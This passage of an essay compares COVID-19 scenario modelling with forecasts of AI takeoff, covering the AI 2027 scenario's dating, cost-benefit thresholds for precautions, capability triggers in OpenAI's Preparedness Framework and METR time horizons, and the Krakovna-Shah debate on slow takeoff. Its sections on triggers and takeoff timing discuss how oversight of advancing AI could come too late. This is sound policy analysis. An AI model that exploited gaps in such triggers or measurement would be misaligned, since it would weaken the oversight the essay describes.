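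The comparison could still rank the options correctly despite errors that would have ruined a forecast. If a model's estimates of admissions are 30% too high under both options, its estimate of how many admissions an early start prevents is also 30% too high, but the early start still comes out ahead. The CDC had stopped posting case forecasts because they failed in surges, but people could tell that vaccinating before winter was better than vaccinating during it without knowing when the next surge would come.

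The size of the benefit was much less certain than its direction. Howerton and colleagues found that in Round 15, one of the booster rounds, actual uptake was within the assumed range in only 9 of 24 weeks. Only about a sixth of Americans ever got the bivalent booster, so the real benefit was probably smaller than the modeled one.

### What made a model useful

Britain's plan for leaving lockdown in spring 2021 combined most of the practices that had worked. Modelers had to project the epidemic without knowing how well vaccines blocked transmission or how people would behave once restrictions ended. According to *Chapter 5*, their scenarios showed that both unknowns were critical, that data on them would come only with time, and that a further wave was very likely as restrictions lifted. The modelers therefore recommended that the government relax restrictions based on data rather than on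 fixed dates.

The government lifted restrictions in four steps, at least five weeks apart, with conditions to meet before each one. The published dates were the earliest each step could happen. For every step, modelers projected a range of paths for the epidemic under different reproduction numbers, and officials could see which path the country was on as data came in. When Delta spread, the government postponed the last step from June 21 to July 19.

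Models' usefulness to governments depended on how quickly results arrived. The American hub took 2 to 10 weeks to get from finished scenarios to published results, which is fine for a booster campaign but can be too slow for a new variant. Brouwer and colleagues advise health departments to start with simple calculations, since a rough estimate with a best and a worst case is often enough. They suggest asking whether avoiding even the best case would take substantial action. If so, officials can act without waiting for a better model, as they could have in Britain in early March 2020.

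Worst-case estimates are harder to use well. In February 2020 officials had one but did too little in response, and in December 2021 newspapers treated a pessimistic range as the expected result. Neither estimate came with a probability or was tied to a decision.

### Should forecasts be judged by their accuracy?

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, argued that bad forecasts had led to bad decisions. One of its examples is New York, where officials warned in March 2020 that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. The number of people in hospital with the virus leveled off in April at about 18,600. The paper blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a failure to check models against results. It also argued that some hospitals had harmed other patients by clearing their wards for COVID-19 patients who never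 came.

*On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, a reply in the same journal by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, argued that this was the wrong test. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare, enormous values account for much of its average. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 large epidemics from the past 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed. The three argued that a single-number forecast of such a quantity is nearly useless, and that finding it was wrong tells us little about whether people were right to take precautions.

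The Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails, shows why. The probability that a loss X is greater than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The median is m × 2^(1/α). The mean is m × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| α | Median loss (m = 1) | Mean loss (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
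| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 1 or less | 2 or more | Infinite |

The median hardly changes from the second row to the third, but the mean grows ninefold. A forecaster who always predicted a loss of about 2 would do well in most years but would badly mislead anyone deciding how much insurance to buy. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite, but a few possible disasters still account for most of it.

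Ioannidis and colleagues accepted part of this and wanted modelers to publish full probability distributions instead of single numbers. But they argued that anyone who considers extreme outcomes has to consider them on every side. A long lockdown can also do extreme damage, through poverty, untreated illness or political unrest, and a model of infections doesn't include any of it.

Taleb and colleagues are right that one outcome can't show that a precaution was foolish, just as arriving safely doesn't show that wearing a seat belt was foolish. Their argument was strong in the first weeks, when waiting was dangerous and the virus was little understood, but it is a weaker guide to later decisions. It gives no way to decide how long to keep schools closed, and it depends on the tail of the distribution, where there is the least data. Accuracy is also a fair test of New York's bed forecast, because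 its purpose was to help hospitals decide how many beds to prepare.

Ioannidis's own estimate was also conditional, and it was misread in the same way as Imperial's. In March 2020 he wrote that *if* 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. More than a million Americans eventually died, and critics still quote the 10,000 as a failed forecast. Still, anyone relying on the estimate for reassurance needed a reason to believe the 1% figure.

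### How *AI 2027* presented its date

*AI 2027* was meant to describe, in more detail than anyone had before, how AI might come to surpass people. Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview (Filan 2026, *50*) that he and his coauthors aimed to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely on the big questions and filled in particulars they knew were individually improbable.

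When work on AI 2027 began, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027. By publication his median was 2028, and Lifland's was later still. They kept the story's date because moving it by a year would have required a lot of rewriting and 2027 was still close to their most likely year. As a commenter pointed out in a discussion of thezvi's post, a footnote on the front page described the scenario as "something like our mode" and said the median was somewhat later. But the summary above the story, which a forum user, Manuel, reposted, called it their "best guess".

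The scenario reached far more people than the footnote did. According to the team's count, which titotal quotes, the website had almost a million visitors within weeks, and a video about the scenario drew millions of views. Kokotajlo's record helped, because in 2021 he had written a scenario for the years up to 2026 that Astral Codex Ten thought could pass for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of what followed. titotal gives a less flattering explanation, that the story was gripping and gained authority from technical appendices that didn't deserve it.

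Lifland told Filan that the title "AI 2027" led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. Some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. When the team's forecasts moved to later dates, newspapers wrote as if a confident prediction had failed. The AI Futures Project lists "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" among the misleading headlines. The team has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

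Journalists should have read the footnote, but the authors could have predicted much of this. People are likely to read a scenario as a forecast when its title names a single year, whatever is in the footnote. The British modelers had at least published a range, while the title "AI 2027" conveys none of the spread in Lifland's estimates. In the interview, recorded before the group's summer 2026 forecasts, he put the 20th percentile for an Automated Coder at about the end of 2027 and the 75th in the late 2030s or around 2040.

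Lifland describes another weakness of a single storyline. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Picking the most likely event at every step therefore produces an unlikely, overly calm story. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more surprises, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

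AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the leading company keeps racing and one in which it slows down, partly because its authors feared that a single ending would look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the main safety problems within a few months, but couldn't come up with one they found believable. That failure may be more useful to a government than the scenario's date, since it concerns what a late slowdown could achieve.

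The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote. The group has also run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with participants including AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was meant to show governments acting as the group thinks they should, including how countries might coordinate. This scenario is closer to the booster comparison than to IHME's curve, because it is about what a policy would achieve.

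### Planning without a reliable date

titotal's strongest objection was to people "basing life decisions" on the *AI 2027* model. Besides recommending robust plans, titotal warned against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

Lifland, posting as elifland, mostly agreed with titotal about what actions to take. He thinks long timelines are plausible and that, with some exceptions, people shouldn't do things that would be disastrous if AI took longer to arrive. But he asked what probability titotal gave to human-level AI by 2030, because choosing a robust plan still requires rough probabilities.

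A rough probability estimate can be enough to decide whether to take a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if takeoff comes before 2030. It is worth taking if the probability of takeoff before then is above C/L. If L is 20, a precaution that costs 1, such as training inspectors, is worth taking above 5%, while one that costs 8, such as a long halt to AI training, is worth taking only above 40%.

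Someone who gives takeoff before 2030 a 10% chance and someone who gives it 35% should therefore both train the inspectors and reject the halt, so their disagreement about timelines doesn't affect either decision. If one of them moved to 50%, the forecast would affect the decision about the halt. So titotal's advice works for cheap precautions, and Lifland's reply applies to expensive ones. Doing nothing also depends on a probability estimate, since it is the right choice only if the danger is unlikely enough.

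The calculation gets harder if the loss could include human extinction. L is then so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, and Taleb's argument leads to this conclusion if nothing limits it. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that drastic policies can also do extreme harm, which applies here too. For example, a government could gain permanent control over a powerful technology, and the calculation should include such harms.

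### Acting on measurements instead of dates

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain level of capability, whenever that happens. Report 9 contained a rule of this kind. In one version, restrictions began when intensive care units admitted 100 COVID-19 patients in a week and ended when weekly admissions fell below 50, so nobody had to know the dates beforehand. In the model, restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time.

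The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such triggers for AI, including one that directly concerns takeoff. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it can do AI research entirely without people, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, though the companies and starting points differ.

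A trigger avoids the argument about whether takeoff comes in 2028 or 2038. It doesn't remove the need to forecast, because safeguards take time to build. If capability doubles every T months and the safeguards take B months, work has to start at

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(B/T)

Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguards take eight months to prepare. If the METR time horizon doubles every four months, work on the safeguards has to begin when the horizon reaches 40 hours, but if it doubles every two months, work has to begin at 10 hours. A rule that starts work at 40 hours would then leave only four of the eight months needed. AI R&D feedback, which people most want to guard against, would make the trigger come too late in this way by shortening the doubling time.

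Triggers also depend on who measures them and how well. METR has warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could say with confidence when an AI passed 40 hours. And OpenAI decides for itself whether its models have reached a trigger, while competing with companies that may not stop. The British government also judged for itself in 2021 whether its tests had been met, but anyone could check the public figures for hospital admissions. Triggers for AI would be more credible if outsiders did the measuring and the law required the response.

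### Would a slow takeoff leave time to respond?

All this assumes that governments act on what they see. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to question that assumption. People who hope for a slow takeoff expect it to bring experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. Governments had all three with COVID-19. Most countries failed to apply their experience of SARS. Many wasted February, when they already had warnings and could have stocked up on masks and tests. As late as March, articles still claimed that the disease was no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

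Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the pandemic brought many new problems at once, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas he expected the underlying causes of dangerous AI behavior to stay much the same as systems improve. He also argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting years. He added that people can study failures in weak AI systems and prevent them in stronger ones, while nobody can rule out new diseases.

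Krakovna answered that the shortages had been easy to foresee, and that better laboratory safety and less contact with wild animals could prevent some pandemics. Shah replied that these measures lower the risk without removing it. But after another commenter pressed the point, Shah agreed that governments had failed even at familiar problems, so the novelty of the pandemic didn't explain much.

The growth rates support Shah's point about time. Early COVID-19 doubled every 3.5 days, so a two-month delay would allow about 17 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 100,000. The METR time horizon doubles every 129 days, so the same delay would allow growth of about 40%. In the interview with Filan, Lifland gave a median of two years for getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, so a two-month response would use up a twelfth of that time.

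The British record supports Krakovna's doubt that governments would use that time. All four UK governments knew the worst case in February 2020 but wasted the month because they did not decide to act. In March, full hospitals in Italy forced a decision within days. Shah had conceded that AI may never produce such a crisis, since warning signs might lead to rules that address the latest incident but not the larger danger. A takeoff slow enough to give governments years to respond might also let them keep putting off a response.
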